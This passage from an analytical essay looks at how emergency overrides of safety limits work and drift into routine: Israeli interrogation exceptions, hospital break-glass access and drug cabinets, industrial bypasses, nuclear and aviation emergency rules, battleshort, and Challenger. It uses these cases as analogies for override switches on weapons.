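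Gross (2004), in *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?*, proposes keeping the ban on torture absolute but accepting that an official may step outside the law in a catastrophic case. Society then decides how to respond. *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004), a blog post about the article, mentions public pardon and even praise as possible responses. Punishment must also be possible, or the ban would mean nothing. Because officials cannot know the response in advance, presumably only someone convinced that the catastrophe was real would take the risk. Gross's model therefore predicts very few violations, provided that officials admit them and the public is truly free to condemn them.

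### What happened in Israel

Israel has tried versions of two of these approaches. In 1987 a commission under Moshe Landau, a retired Supreme Court justice, examined how the General Security Service (also known as the Shin Bet, and later as the Israel Security Agency) questioned people suspected of terrorism. The *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987* concluded that interrogators should normally use psychological pressure and deception, but that when these failed, "a moderate degree of physical coercion cannot be avoided". It based this permission on the defence of necessity in Israel's criminal law, which excuses a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm.

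The scheme had many of the parts of a break-glass design. A classified set of directives listed the permitted methods and, for those that needed approval, the rank that could give it. A committee of ministers supervised the rules, interrogators had to report what they did, and the commission recommended inspections by the State Comptroller, Israel's government auditor. But the condition for using coercion was loose from the start. The commission held that necessity could justify it even before an attack was imminent, if one was likely to happen at any moment, and Walzer would have refused an exception on those terms.

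By the 1990s Israel's security service regarded violent shaking as its harshest method. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the government's lawyers told the Israeli Supreme Court that interrogators shook suspects only in very specific cases and as a last resort. Interrogators first had to weigh the severity of the danger and the urgency of the information, look for an alternative and have the suspect's health assessed. According to The Independent, they also needed authorisation from the top of the service.

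These rules did not make shaking rare. In 1995, Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said that 8,000 detainees had been shaken, according to B'Tselem's *Legitimizing Torture* (1997). Abd Samad Salman Harizat died that year after interrogators shook him. Earlier in 1995, the government had given interrogators more leeway with suspected Islamic militants, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported.

The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem later estimated how often the service used force of any kind. *Routine Torture* (1998), its report, estimated that the service questioned between 1,000 and 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85 per cent of them. The percentage is uncertain because B'Tselem was campaigning against these methods and relied partly on lawyers and other rights organisations. Even so, the true percentage would have to be far lower for torture to have been exceptional.

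Interrogators also applied the exception to people it was not meant to cover. B'Tselem (1992) reported on interviews with 41 Palestinians who had been interrogated, and found that none was guilty, or even suspected, of the kind of terrorist activity that the Landau Commission had cited to justify physical pressure.

Israel's State Comptroller, the state's own auditor, provides the best evidence, since she was sympathetic to the interrogators and praised their dedication. Her office examined interrogations between 1988 and 1992, when the first Palestinian uprising greatly increased the number of suspects. According to the summary in her *Report of the State Comptroller Regarding Interrogations in the Israel Security Agency* (2000), veteran and even senior interrogators in Gaza committed severe and systematic breaches of the Landau rules. They knew the rules and broke them deliberately. Some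 lied in court, and some lied to their superiors. The service's leaders neither asked ministers to change the rules nor stopped the breaches.

The Landau Commission had provided for outside review, but the auditor's review also came too late to restrain anybody. In 1995 she gave the full report to a parliamentary subcommittee, which kept even the summary secret from the public until 2000.

Dershowitz could fairly object that this was not his proposal. The Landau rules were secret and officers inside the service gave the approvals, whereas he wants a judge to decide and the record to be open. But Israeli judges did sometimes have to decide while an interrogation was under way. In November 1996 a detainee named Muhammad Hamdan asked the Supreme Court to stop the use of force against him, and the service agreed to an interim order, saying it had no intention of using force at that stage. The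 next day it asked the judges to cancel the order, and they did so that same day. Their decision, reprinted in the ICRC's casebook, says secret evidence convinced them that there was good reason to suspect Hamdan had information that could save lives. They added that they were not permitting the service to break the law and had no information about the methods it planned to use.

A judge asked for a torture warrant would be in much the same position. The evidence would come from the people asking for permission, nobody could test it in the time available, and people might die if the judge refused. One case is not enough to tell how often judges would refuse, but it gives little reason to expect frequent refusals.

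Supporters of the methods could point to results. According to The Independent, interrogators obtained a confession from a man named Balbisi, who then led them to an unused bomb. In the Los Angeles Times' *Rabin Seeks OK for More Force in Grilling Suspects*, Rabin and the head of the service said that two suspects gave information about a Hamas network after "violent shaking". It is difficult to know what other methods would have produced, but some of the information may well have saved lives. That was always the best argument for the exception, though it does not show that the exception stayed within its limits.

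### After the 1999 judgment

In September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the General Security Service had no authority to shake suspects, force them to crouch on tiptoe or tie them in painful positions. The judges accepted that an interrogator who used force in a real emergency might later plead necessity at a criminal trial. But they said that defence covered an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event, so the government could not turn it into standing instructions. If the state wanted interrogators to have such powers, parliament would have to pass a law.

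One Israeli Supreme Court judge, Yaakov Kedmi, suggested postponing the judgment's effect for a year. During that year, the security service could use exceptional methods on a "ticking bomb" suspect if the Attorney General expressly authorised it first. The court did not adopt his suggestion.

The law now resembled Gross's model, with a general ban and an excuse available only afterwards. But the judges had also said that the Attorney General could issue guidelines on when not to prosecute interrogators. Elyakim Rubinstein did so in October 1999, less than two months after the judgment. Lein (2007) points out in *Absolute Prohibition* that the guidelines called for internal instructions on whom interrogators should consult and who should authorise physical means. This made the exception a procedure again, although the court had said that necessity could not be the basis for one.

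The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, in an archived report from 2008 or earlier, counted 90 "ticking bomb" cases since the judgment in which the service had received approval for extraordinary methods. B'Tselem had earlier estimated that at least 850 people a year were tortured. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts only official approvals, but the judgment probably reduced the use of the harshest methods.

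It did not make them rare among the 73 Palestinians whose testimony Lein studied for B'Tselem and HaMoked, another Israeli human rights group. Israeli forces had arrested all 73 between July 2005 and January 2006. More than a third described at least one "special" method, such as beating, sleep deprivation for over 24 hours or the forced arching of the back over a seat. None reported shaking, though six described interrogators suddenly jerking their bodies forward while their hands were cuffed to the chair. The sample was not representative, and more than half were what Lein calls "senior detainees", who reported these methods more often than the others.

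Gross's model also requires a real risk of punishment, and interrogators faced almost none. Lein found that the State Attorney's Office had received more than 500 complaints of ill-treatment since 2001 without ordering a single criminal investigation. The official who examined the complaints worked for the security service and answered to its head. When he found abuse, prosecutors accepted necessity as an excuse and closed the file. B'Tselem and HaMoked's *Backed by the System* (2015) drew on the testimony of 116 Palestinians interrogated at one facility in 2013 and 2014, and still found blatant violations of the 1999 ruling.

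Israel's experience best supports Shue's prediction. It is strong evidence against exceptions that a security service administers for itself, and somewhat weaker evidence against Dershowitz's proposal, because Israeli judges never had the formal power to grant or refuse a warrant. Gross's prediction remains largely untested, because interrogators did not openly confess to breaking the law, so the public had no occasion to forgive or condemn them.

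For a weapon, the evidence from Israel is relevant mainly to the case of the full ward. If a force tells its commanders they may fire on a protected hospital in a supreme emergency, they will have to decide under pressure what counts as one, as the Israeli interrogators did.

Gross's alternative depends on officials being able to disobey the ban. An interrogator always can, but a commander whose weapon blocks prohibited fire can do so only if an engineer has built in an override. If there is an override, the means of breaking the law exists before any emergency begins, even if the manual forbids using it. Without one, the ban is absolute for that weapon, and a commander determined to break it must find another weapon or a crew willing to fire by hand.

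## How do hospitals let staff break access rules, and how often do they?

Hospitals had to decide whether to let staff override limits on access to patient records, and weapons engineers face a similar choice. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at an emergency department at night. The doctor on duty needs to know the patient's allergies and current medicines, but the software shows the record only to the patient's usual team. Refusing the doctor access could kill the patient. But if the software opened every record to every doctor who asked, staff could read the records of their neighbours and colleagues.

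Better rules would only partly solve this. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, argues that access to information matters more than privacy in a crisis, and that clinicians need a way to bypass strict rules because care is often too unpredictable to fit them. Break-glass is meant to provide that bypass.

### What US law requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical records in the United States. Its Security Rule, published in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires hospitals to establish, and implement as needed, procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency. Some other measures, such as automatic logoff after a period of inactivity, are only "addressable", which means that a hospital may document why a measure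 would be unreasonable and use a reasonable alternative if there is one.

The Security Rule does not mention break-glass or require a warning, a stated reason or an expiry time for emergency access. Its only examples of emergencies are events that damage computer systems, such as fires. Other parts of the rule provide accountability by requiring hospitals to give each user a unique identifier, record and examine activity in their systems, regularly review records such as audit logs, and punish staff who break the security policies. The rule sets no minimum number of accesses to review. Some institutions add some requirements of their own. The University of Rhode Island's *URI HIPAA Security Policy*, for example, requires its health units to define the logging and auditing required when staff use emergency access.

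The US armed forces apply the same rule to their own patients. The Military Health System's *Access Controls* (2022) calls for technical procedures for emergency access. It also calls for unique identifiers so that auditors can trace inappropriate access to a person.

### One access, step by step

*A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues) describes a working system that Hospital S. João in Porto built to comply with a 2005 Portuguese law on genetic information. Getting from the law to working software took four years and four months, and the hospital spent more than half of that time defining the detailed rules the software would enforce.

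The hospital's ethics commission authorised 11 doctors to read reports that contain genetic information. When any other doctor wants one, the process runs as follows:

1. The doctor selects a report that the software has tagged as genetic.
2. The access platform checks the doctor's login and profile, and finds that the doctor is not authorised but may break the glass.
3. A window tells the doctor this and warns about the consequences of going on.
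4. The doctor turns back or continues, choosing a reason from a list or typing one.
5. The software opens that report.
6. An audit table stores the time of the warning, the session, the report, the doctor's choice and the reason. It stores the attempt even if the doctor turned back.
7. Once a week the software emails a summary to the doctor's superior, who can ask for a justification or begin disciplinary action.

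This probably takes the doctor only a few seconds. The software doesn't check whether there is an emergency. It relies on the doctor knowing that a superior will see the summary, possibly several days later.

Other hospitals grant access for a period of time. Norway's Auditor General tested the record systems of four hospital trusts in 2014 and reported the results in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. Staff who stated a reason could open the record of a patient who was not currently in their care. A wider emergency right covered all patients, across physical health, mental health and addiction treatment. Access under the ordinary rule lasted one hour in Oslo and 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway. The North Norway system ended access on time but failed to limit it to the employee who requested it, so colleagues in other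 departments could also open the record for the full 24 hours.

### The logic of permit, deny and break

Ordinary access control sets in advance who may do what. In a 2000 paper, the computer scientist Dean Povey proposed an alternative called "optimistic security", which presumes that a user who exceeds their permissions has a good reason. *Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) summarises his argument that fixed permissions create risks of their own, because a user may need to exceed them in a medical emergency, and that a system should therefore constrain such access instead of simply refusing it.

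Later researchers built this idea into role-based access control, in which permissions belong to jobs such as doctor or nurse. Ferreira and Lenzini give a compact version in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation in Role-based Access Control for Healthcare*. A permission *p* pairs an operation with an object, such as reading a certain blood test. Each *p* has a second permission, BTG(*p*), which lets its holder break the glass on *p*. The policy is a set π of user-permission pairs. When a user *u* asks for *p*, the software first looks for (*u*, *p*) in π. If the pair is missing and the user agrees to break the glass, the software looks for (*u*, BTG(*p*)).

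| Is (*u*, *p*) in the policy? | Is (*u*, BTG(*p*)) in the policy? | Does the user agree to break the glass? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Either | Not asked | Permit |
| No | Yes | Yes | Permit, with obligations |
| No | Yes | No | Deny |
| No | No | Either | Deny |

An obligation is an action that the access triggers, such as an alert to a responsible person. Nobody holds BTG(*p*) by default, so whoever writes the policy has to decide in advance who may override which restriction.

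In an earlier model, the glass stayed broken after one user broke it, so others in the same role could use the record without any obligations until somebody repaired it. Ferreira and Lenzini dropped this feature because it seemed to invite abuse. They also note that in their own version, a doctor who occasionally stands in for a colleague must hold the right to break the glass from the start, and could misuse it while the colleague is at work. They propose delegation, which lets someone pass on a permission only when it becomes necessary and take it back later.

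Attribute-based access control can consider more than a person's job, such as whether a nurse is on shift or whether a doctor is treating the patient. The design by Tasali and colleagues for connected medical devices adds an emergency mode to such a system. An override covers one patient's records and devices and lasts until a clinician ends it, because a preset time limit might expire during treatment. Some actions remain forbidden even in an emergency, such as changing the access rules.

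If the paper's system cannot meet an obligation, perhaps because the network is too busy to carry detailed logs, it grants access anyway. It then enters an "uncontrolled" state and returns to normal only after an audit that is at least partly manual. The paper formally verifies a sample policy but leaves performance testing for later.

Real hospital rules can be just as mixed. One of the largest US health-care groups, studied by Tasali and colleagues, lets clinicians break the glass for most of its limits but makes a few absolute. Clinicians don't have to break the glass for patients on their own team's list, or for patients they have seen in the past 30 days or will see in the next 30. Most clinicians can open most other records by giving a reason. But a primary care doctor cannot open the records of a federally funded addiction clinic, even in an emergency, although emergency and mental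 health clinicians can.

### How often staff use it

These models assume that emergencies are rare. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, tested that assumption on the access logs of a hospital that used exceptions extensively. They found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites figures from a Norwegian study, probably the same one. Staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45 per cent of users had done so.

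Staff probably used the override so often because their normal permissions did not match their work. It seems unlikely that half of those patients were in an emergency, or that nearly half of the staff were snooping. If a clinic treats patients whom the software has assigned to another department, its staff will routinely break the glass to do their jobs.

The Porto system protected a much narrower class of information, and its results look better at first. Over 15 weeks in 2009, doctors outside the authorised group tried to open genetic reports 385 times. After reading the warning, they went ahead 208 times (54 per cent). They stopped the other 177 times, mostly by answering "no" and in a few cases by closing the browser.

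The warning stopped nearly half of all attempts, but it is hard to say what that achieved. Some doctors who turned back may have needed the report, and Farinha and colleagues note that others may have mistaken the window for a software fault and tried again. The researchers did not assess how many of the 208 accesses were justified. The most common reason doctors gave was that they urgently needed the information, which the researchers thought should be more specific. Some doctors said they should have been in the authorised group.

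The researchers also compared the 2009 period with the same weeks of 2008, when there was no warning. They divided the number of accesses by the number of genetic reports on file, and for unauthorised users this ratio fell from 17 to 11 per cent. The second figure includes attempts that ended at the warning, so completed accesses fell further, to about 6 per cent. But the number of reports on file had tripled, and if doctors mostly want recent reports, the ratio would have fallen without any warning. The number of reports that unauthorised doctors opened rose from roughly 186 to 208, although break-glass may well have prevented a larger increase.

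### How much anyone reviews

Rostad and Edsberg also found that auditing the log for misuse was impractical because the log was so large and the reasons in it were uninformative. The Norwegian audit suggests that this had not improved much by 2014. In all four trusts, the software accepted any word or character as a reason, so a doctor could type a full stop and continue. Staff complained that the ready-made reasons did not fit their work.

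Oslo's university hospital estimated that its staff looked up patient records more than 100 million times a year. It checked the access logs for prominent people's records twice a year, and also checked logs for patients who suspected improper access. The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St Olavs Hospital in Trondheim about ten a year. These three trusts and a fourth all admitted that their methods were unsuitable for finding snoopers. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, said that catching one would be almost a matter of chance.

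Even a thorough review of the log would sometimes have blamed the wrong person, because employees in three of the four Oslo departments that the auditors tested had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords. Staff on a busy ward have strong reasons to share a login.

The hospital trust in Bergen reviewed its emergency access log every month. It usually gave emergency access only to doctors, which presumably kept the log short enough to read. The trust in North Norway also gave it to secretaries and nursing assistants. Over three years, that trust registered 22 irregularities involving patient records, dismissed two people and gave nine others written warnings.

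Software can do some of the searching. At a large academic medical centre in 2018, a monitoring system flagged 444 employees in seven months for opening records without permission when they were not treating the patient. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports that 219 of them received an email the same night saying that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. A message within hours is a large improvement on the weekly summary in Porto. The system depends on the hospital knowing who is treating whom, but hospital records usually contain that information.

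*Did You Break the Glass Properly?* (Al Amin, Shah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate check. A doctor asks for emergency access and a senior colleague approves it, each signing with a private cryptographic key. The system notifies the patient or an emergency contact and records the access on a blockchain, a shared ledger that its users cannot alter without detection. Independent auditors, such as regulators, insurers or other hospitals, then vote "compliant", "non-compliant" or "impossible to determine", and the most common answer wins. A tie between compliant and non-compliant counts as non-compliant. If too few auditors respond, someone has to investigate.

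The researchers tried parts of this design on test networks, not in a hospital. It separates the person who breaks the rule from the people who judge it, which Porto's emails to a superior did not fully do. But it is not break-glass in the strict sense, because the doctor must find a senior colleague before the record opens. The audit log can prove that two people signed at 3:12 in the emergency room, but it has no field for the patient's condition, so auditors would need other evidence to decide whether there was an emergency.

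### Blocking dangerous drugs

Opening the wrong record rarely injures anyone, but hospitals also use software to stop dangerous prescriptions, and a patient can die if a clinician wrongly overrides the software or if the software wrongly blocks a drug. Most prescribing software only gives warnings, and Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that numerous studies have found that clinicians often override them. An obvious response is to make the warnings much harder to override.

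In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested software that imposed a near-absolute block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic that can make warfarin cause serious bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order after about 57 per cent of alerts, compared with about 14 per cent in the group without the block. But the researchers found that the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin, and the trial ended early.

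The block prevented many combinations and caused four delays. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled, so it could not show that the block saved more people than it endangered. The designers had chosen a combination that is nearly always a bad idea, and some patients still needed one of the drugs without delay. A general rule about hospitals and rocket launchers would probably have more exceptions.

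In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville went to an automated drug cabinet to get Versed, a sedative, for a patient who was about to have a scan. The nurse typed the first letters of the name, but the drug did not come up because the cabinet listed medicines by their generic names. The nurse then used the override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. The patient died, and a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide in 2022.

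The nurse had missed several warnings, including one on the vial, but also told the state nursing board that staff at the hospital used the override every day. A nurse who regularly overrides the cabinet for routine supplies will not see the override as a sign of danger.

Hospitals other than Vanderbilt have also had frequent overrides. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a 2025 review of research on drug cabinets, reports that many studies had looked into unnecessarily frequent overrides. The main protection an override removes is the pharmacist's check of the order. Nurses sometimes used overrides because there were queues at the cabinet or because they were confused about when the rules allowed them. Remedies in the review include having doctors write prescriptions on time and making nurses select a medical reason for each override,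 so that administrators can find and fix problems.

Most of these causes have little to do with emergencies, and better management of ordinary work would reduce many of them. A force that wanted to keep permissive overrides rare would similarly have to correct its maps and no-strike lists quickly, so that commanders did not learn to rely on the override to get around routine mistakes. Bypasses have also become habitual in plants and aircraft.

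### What does not carry over to weapons

Medical break-glass access works tolerably well partly because hospitals can often repair the damage. If a doctor opens the wrong record, the hospital can close it, inform the patient and discipline the doctor. The remedy is imperfect because the doctor can't forget a diagnosis, but the patient survives and can complain. Deaths from a strike on an occupied hospital ward can't be reversed. In this respect, emergency overrides on drug cabinets are a better model for weapons than overrides on patient records, and their history is less encouraging.

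This difference also weakens the argument for granting access when in doubt. Tasali and colleagues grant access even when logging fails, because a locked device might kill the patient, while an audit can deal with most improper access later. In the launcher case, wrongly refusing access and wrongly granting it can both kill, so a weapon's designer cannot assume that granting it is safer.

Hospital reviewers also have most of the facts. They can read the record, check when the patient arrived and ask the nurse who was on duty. The patient may also notice something wrong and report it, as happened in Trondheim. An officer reviewing a strike may have only the sensor data the commander acted on, because the enemy holds the ground and the witnesses are dead or out of reach.

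Unlike most doctors, a commander faces an enemy who wants the override to go wrong. The enemy could place a launcher beside a hospital ward to provoke an override, then blame the commander for the result. It could also jam the link that carries the log. A weapon that copied the medical design would then record less but still allow the override.

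## How do plants, aircraft and warships bypass their safety limits?

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic protections that work much like an encoded limit. They stop an action without human approval, and they are sometimes wrong. Engineers have therefore long switched these protections off temporarily, but their practice requires the plant to put a substitute safeguard in place, a requirement the hospital record systems lacked.

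### Bypassing an automatic shutdown

A safety instrumented system shuts a process down before it becomes dangerous. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) describes its three parts. Sensors measure quantities such as temperature, flow or level. A logic solver, usually a specialised computer, compares the readings with a trip level. Final elements, such as shut-off valves, act on the process.

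Suppose a pump is filling a fuel tank. If the level gets too high, an alarm sounds and an operator should stop the flow. If nobody does, the level reaches the trip point and the safety system closes the filling valve.

If the sensor fails and reads "full" when the tank is half empty, the valve closes and stays closed. This is the industrial equivalent of a mistaken refusal. The operator can bypass the trip and keep filling the tank, but must first establish that the sensor is faulty and that the tank is not full. The commander must answer the same kind of question before deciding that the launcher is in the quarry.

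Most bypasses are routine. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, lists start-up, testing and maintenance as reasons for them. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes a clause from IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems. The clause requires "compensating measures" that keep the process safe while the protection is off. The plant must also set operating limits, including a maximum duration, and tell operators what to do before and during the bypass and before they remove it.

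For the tank, an engineer might assess what the trip was guarding against and how much risk its absence adds. A manager would then approve the bypass under the plant's procedure for controlling changes, and a worker would stand at the tank with a hand-held gauge and a radio, ready to close the valve by hand. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says that such a worker needs constant contact with the control room and clear instructions on what to do at once if an alarm sounds. If the plant chose a substitute device just before the bypass, someone should inspect it and verify that it works.

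The bypass switch needs a key or a password. The institute warns against sharing passwords openly, which was one of the weaknesses in the Norwegian hospitals. While the bypass is on, an alarm or indicator should show the control room that the protection is off, according to Instrumentation Tools. The site says an instrument behind a protective function of the ordinary control system should be out of service for no more than 14 days. The plant also needs a management system to make sure that somebody removes the bypass when it is no longer needed, because a plant with a forgotten bypass appears to run normally until something goes wrong, such as a tank overflowing.

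A break-glass design for weapons could borrow the compensating measure, so that if a commander lifts the block on the hospital, another safeguard temporarily replaces it. An observer who can see the wards could keep the power to stop the attack until the last moment, or the weapon could be limited to its smallest warhead. These measures would help in the quarry and car park cases. No substitute can protect the patients in the full ward, because the attack itself endangers them.

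The comparison is limited because a plant that cannot find an adequate substitute can usually stop the pump and lose some production, whereas people in the town may die if the commander stops.

AIChE also recommends designing safeguards with redundant devices, so that workers can repair one device without disabling the safeguard. For the same reason, a weapon with two independent ways of determining its position would need fewer overrides.

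### The nuclear emergency rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor with technical specifications that limit how the plant may run. In an emergency, obeying one of these limits could make matters worse. In July 1982 the commissioners voted 5–0 to publish a proposed exception, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1982), and the final rule followed in 1983.

In an emergency, section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a nuclear plant take "reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification". The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no "immediately apparent" action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance counts the plant's own staff as part of the public.

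The phrase "immediately apparent" makes this test easier to meet than the plea of necessity in international law, which fails if any lawful alternative existed. A reactor crew only has to show that no adequate alternative was obvious in the time they had.

Section 50.54(y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone acts. Some people in the industry doubted that a more senior manager could decide alone, because a security plan template approved by NRC staff also required the operator's agreement. To settle the question, the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition* (2008) proposed that the decision pass up the chain of command to someone more senior, if available. That person would not need an operator's licence or the operator's agreement, although a plant could choose to require both. This makes responsibility clear,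 but it can also move the decision away from the person who best understands the controls.

According to the eCFR, the plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical and within one hour, unless it has already reported the event by declaring an emergency. It must also send a written report, generally within 60 days. The centre that takes the first call is staffed day and night and records every conversation.

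In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abolish all prompt reports of events short of a declared emergency. It argued that the reports distract key staff who are dealing with the event, and that inspectors based at the plants hear about such events anyway. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) replied that some reports take little effort, citing the one-hour report as an example because a crew should know when it has departed from its licence. It added that telling the inspectors was voluntary and that nobody recorded those conversations. Prompt reports can also lead to inspections. In 2015 the NRC decided to send a special inspection to the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland within about 24 hours of both its reactors shutting down.

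Plants seldom use the exception. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* used notifications from 2000 to 2022 to estimate 0.005 departures per reactor per year, or about one for every 200 years of reactor operation. Plants reported that their reactor protection systems had activated about 90 times as often. The analysis accompanied a later plan to drop several other prompt reports but keep the one for departures.

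The estimate leaves out departures that a plant reported as part of a declared emergency, which probably include some of the most serious. It also counts every notification, whether or not the departure was justified, so it is evidence that departures are rare but provides little evidence about abuse. Even so, these departures are far rarer than the routine overrides in Norwegian hospitals.

This is probably partly because reactor crews have other ways to deal with ordinary problems. The technical specifications state what to do when the plant cannot meet one of their limits. If obeying a requirement would force a shutdown with no benefit to health or safety, the plant can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, an agreement not to enforce the requirement for a specified period. NRC guidance distinguishes this from the emergency rule, under which the plant acts without prior approval.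 NRC staff should still consider penalties for whatever caused the problem. Hospital doctors whose permissions did not fit their work had no similar options.

### The pilot's emergency rule

US aviation law gives the person at the controls much more discretion. Under section 91.3 of Title 14, set out in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule of Part 91, the general rules of flight, "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot doesn't need prior approval and has to send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report only if the agency asks for one.

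A pilot with smoke in the cockpit may descend through airspace that is normally closed or exceed a speed limit on the way to a runway. The deviation must be in proportion to the danger. The permission ends once the smoke has cleared and the aircraft is safe, so the rule doesn't need a fixed time limit.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's 2001 *Legal Briefing* explains that the reporting provision in section 91.3 applies only if there was an in-flight emergency and the pilot deviated from a rule. If an engine fails but the pilot lands without breaking any rule, the section requires no report. A separate regulation covers pilots who receive priority from air traffic control.

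The rule requires a report only on request, so the reports can't provide a full count of deviations, let alone show how many were unnecessary. The same regulator has a stricter rule for operators whose helicopters carry loads outside the aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency operations* requires them to notify the agency within 10 days of an emergency deviation, even if the agency doesn't ask. Determining whether people abuse an override would require at least this level of reporting.

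### Battleshort

Armed forces already have a switch that overrides safety limits in combat. It is called battleshort, after the practice of "shorting" fuses before a fight so that an overload could not cut the power. On a warship, it may keep a radar or computer running above the temperature at which the equipment would normally shut itself off. The reasoning is that damaging the radar is better than having no radar when a missile arrives.

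According to the US Army's operator's manual for its 5- and 10-kilowatt diesel field generators, the generator normally stops when it detects a fault such as low oil pressure or overheated coolant. With the battleshort switch on, it keeps running through such faults, but the protections against overspeed and short circuits remain active.

The exceptions make sense. An overheated engine may run long enough to be useful, and the worst result is often a ruined engine. An engine that races out of control can fly apart, and a short circuit can start a fire or kill somebody. The unit would probably also lose its power if the engine kept running through either fault. Designers had to decide for each protection whether an emergency could ever justify removing it.

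A power failure on the battleship USS *South Dakota* suggests why they kept the electrical one. During a night battle off Guadalcanal in November 1942, the ship lost power to its radar and most of its guns while Japanese ships were firing at it. By the usual account, the chief engineer had locked down circuit breakers against procedure to keep the ship fighting, which let a fault spread through the electrical system and contributed to the power failure.

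Battleshort lifts an engineering limit that the armed forces set for their own equipment, and they may decide that winning a battle is worth losing a generator. They have no right to give up the protection of patients, though an officer used to battleshort may expect a targeting system to have a similar switch.

### When exceptions become routine

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. The design was supposed to keep hot gas away from the O-rings, but engineers had found heat damage to them as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied the damage and concluded that the seals had enough safety margin, and the flights continued.

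In 1985, after worse damage, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for six consecutive flights before *Challenger*. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials who reviewed *Challenger*'s readiness to fly had not known about the constraint or the waivers. It concluded that managers had waived launch constraints at the expense of flight safety.

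The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the "normalization of deviance". An organisation sees a warning sign, finds a reason to accept it once, and then treats the accepted level as normal. When the next flight causes slightly more damage, engineers compare it with the last flight instead of the original design. The waivers were part of the official procedure, with stated reasons and signatures, so the people who issued them were following the rules. Vaughan did not think the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

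These waivers suggest that keeping records may not be enough to keep overrides rare. Each waiver was recorded, and a reviewer who looked at one alone might well have approved it, but the danger was visible across the series. Reviewers therefore need to count overrides and ask why the same limit is repeatedly overridden. The reactor regulator's figures make this possible, but the pilot's rule does not.

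The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in temperatures far below those of any earlier launch. Their managers first supported them, then reversed the recommendation after NASA officials challenged it. Normalization had made the damage seem acceptable to the organisation but not to everyone in it, and the doubters had no power to stop the launch.

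Industrial bypasses can drift in the same way. In August 2008 a tank exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, while workers were restarting a production unit. The tank, called a residue treater, broke down waste that contained an unstable insecticide. Operators were supposed to fill it with solvent and heat it before adding the waste, and safety interlocks were meant to block the waste until they had.

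The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and found that staff had bypassed these devices. The heater was too weak to bring the tank up to temperature easily, so operators had made a habit of starting the feed early and letting the reaction supply the rest of the heat. On the night of the accident, the waste built up in the tank and then reacted out of control.

The bypass began as a workaround for a bad heater, much as nurses had used the drug cabinet override to avoid slow paperwork. Replacing the heater would have removed the reason for the bypass. The board found other causes, including poor training on a new control system and an inadequate safety review before the restart.

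### Who bears the danger

In both the tank explosion and the *Challenger* disaster, the people who overrode the limit were not the ones who suffered most. The explosion killed two workers whom control room staff had sent to find out why the pressure in the tank was rising, and emergency officials told more than 40,000 people in the area to stay indoors. Mulloy and the other managers who approved *Challenger*'s launch were on the ground.

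By contrast, if a pilot breaks a rule without good reason and the aircraft crashes, the pilot will probably die too. This is a strong reason to be careful, and it helps explain why regulators can accept a rule that requires no advance approval and almost no reporting. It cannot be the whole explanation, because eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives almost exactly the same right to deviate to the pilot of a small drone, who is standing safely on the ground.

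In both aviation rules, the override serves much the same interest as the limit it lifts. The table compares the overrides on this point.

| Override | Whom or what the limit protects | What the override is for | Is the person who decides in danger from it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor, emergency rule | The public and plant staff | Protecting the same people | Usually, if they are at the plant |
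| Aircraft pilot | People aboard, in other aircraft and on the ground | Mostly protecting the same people | Yes |
| Drone pilot | People in other aircraft and on the ground | Mostly protecting the same people | Rarely |
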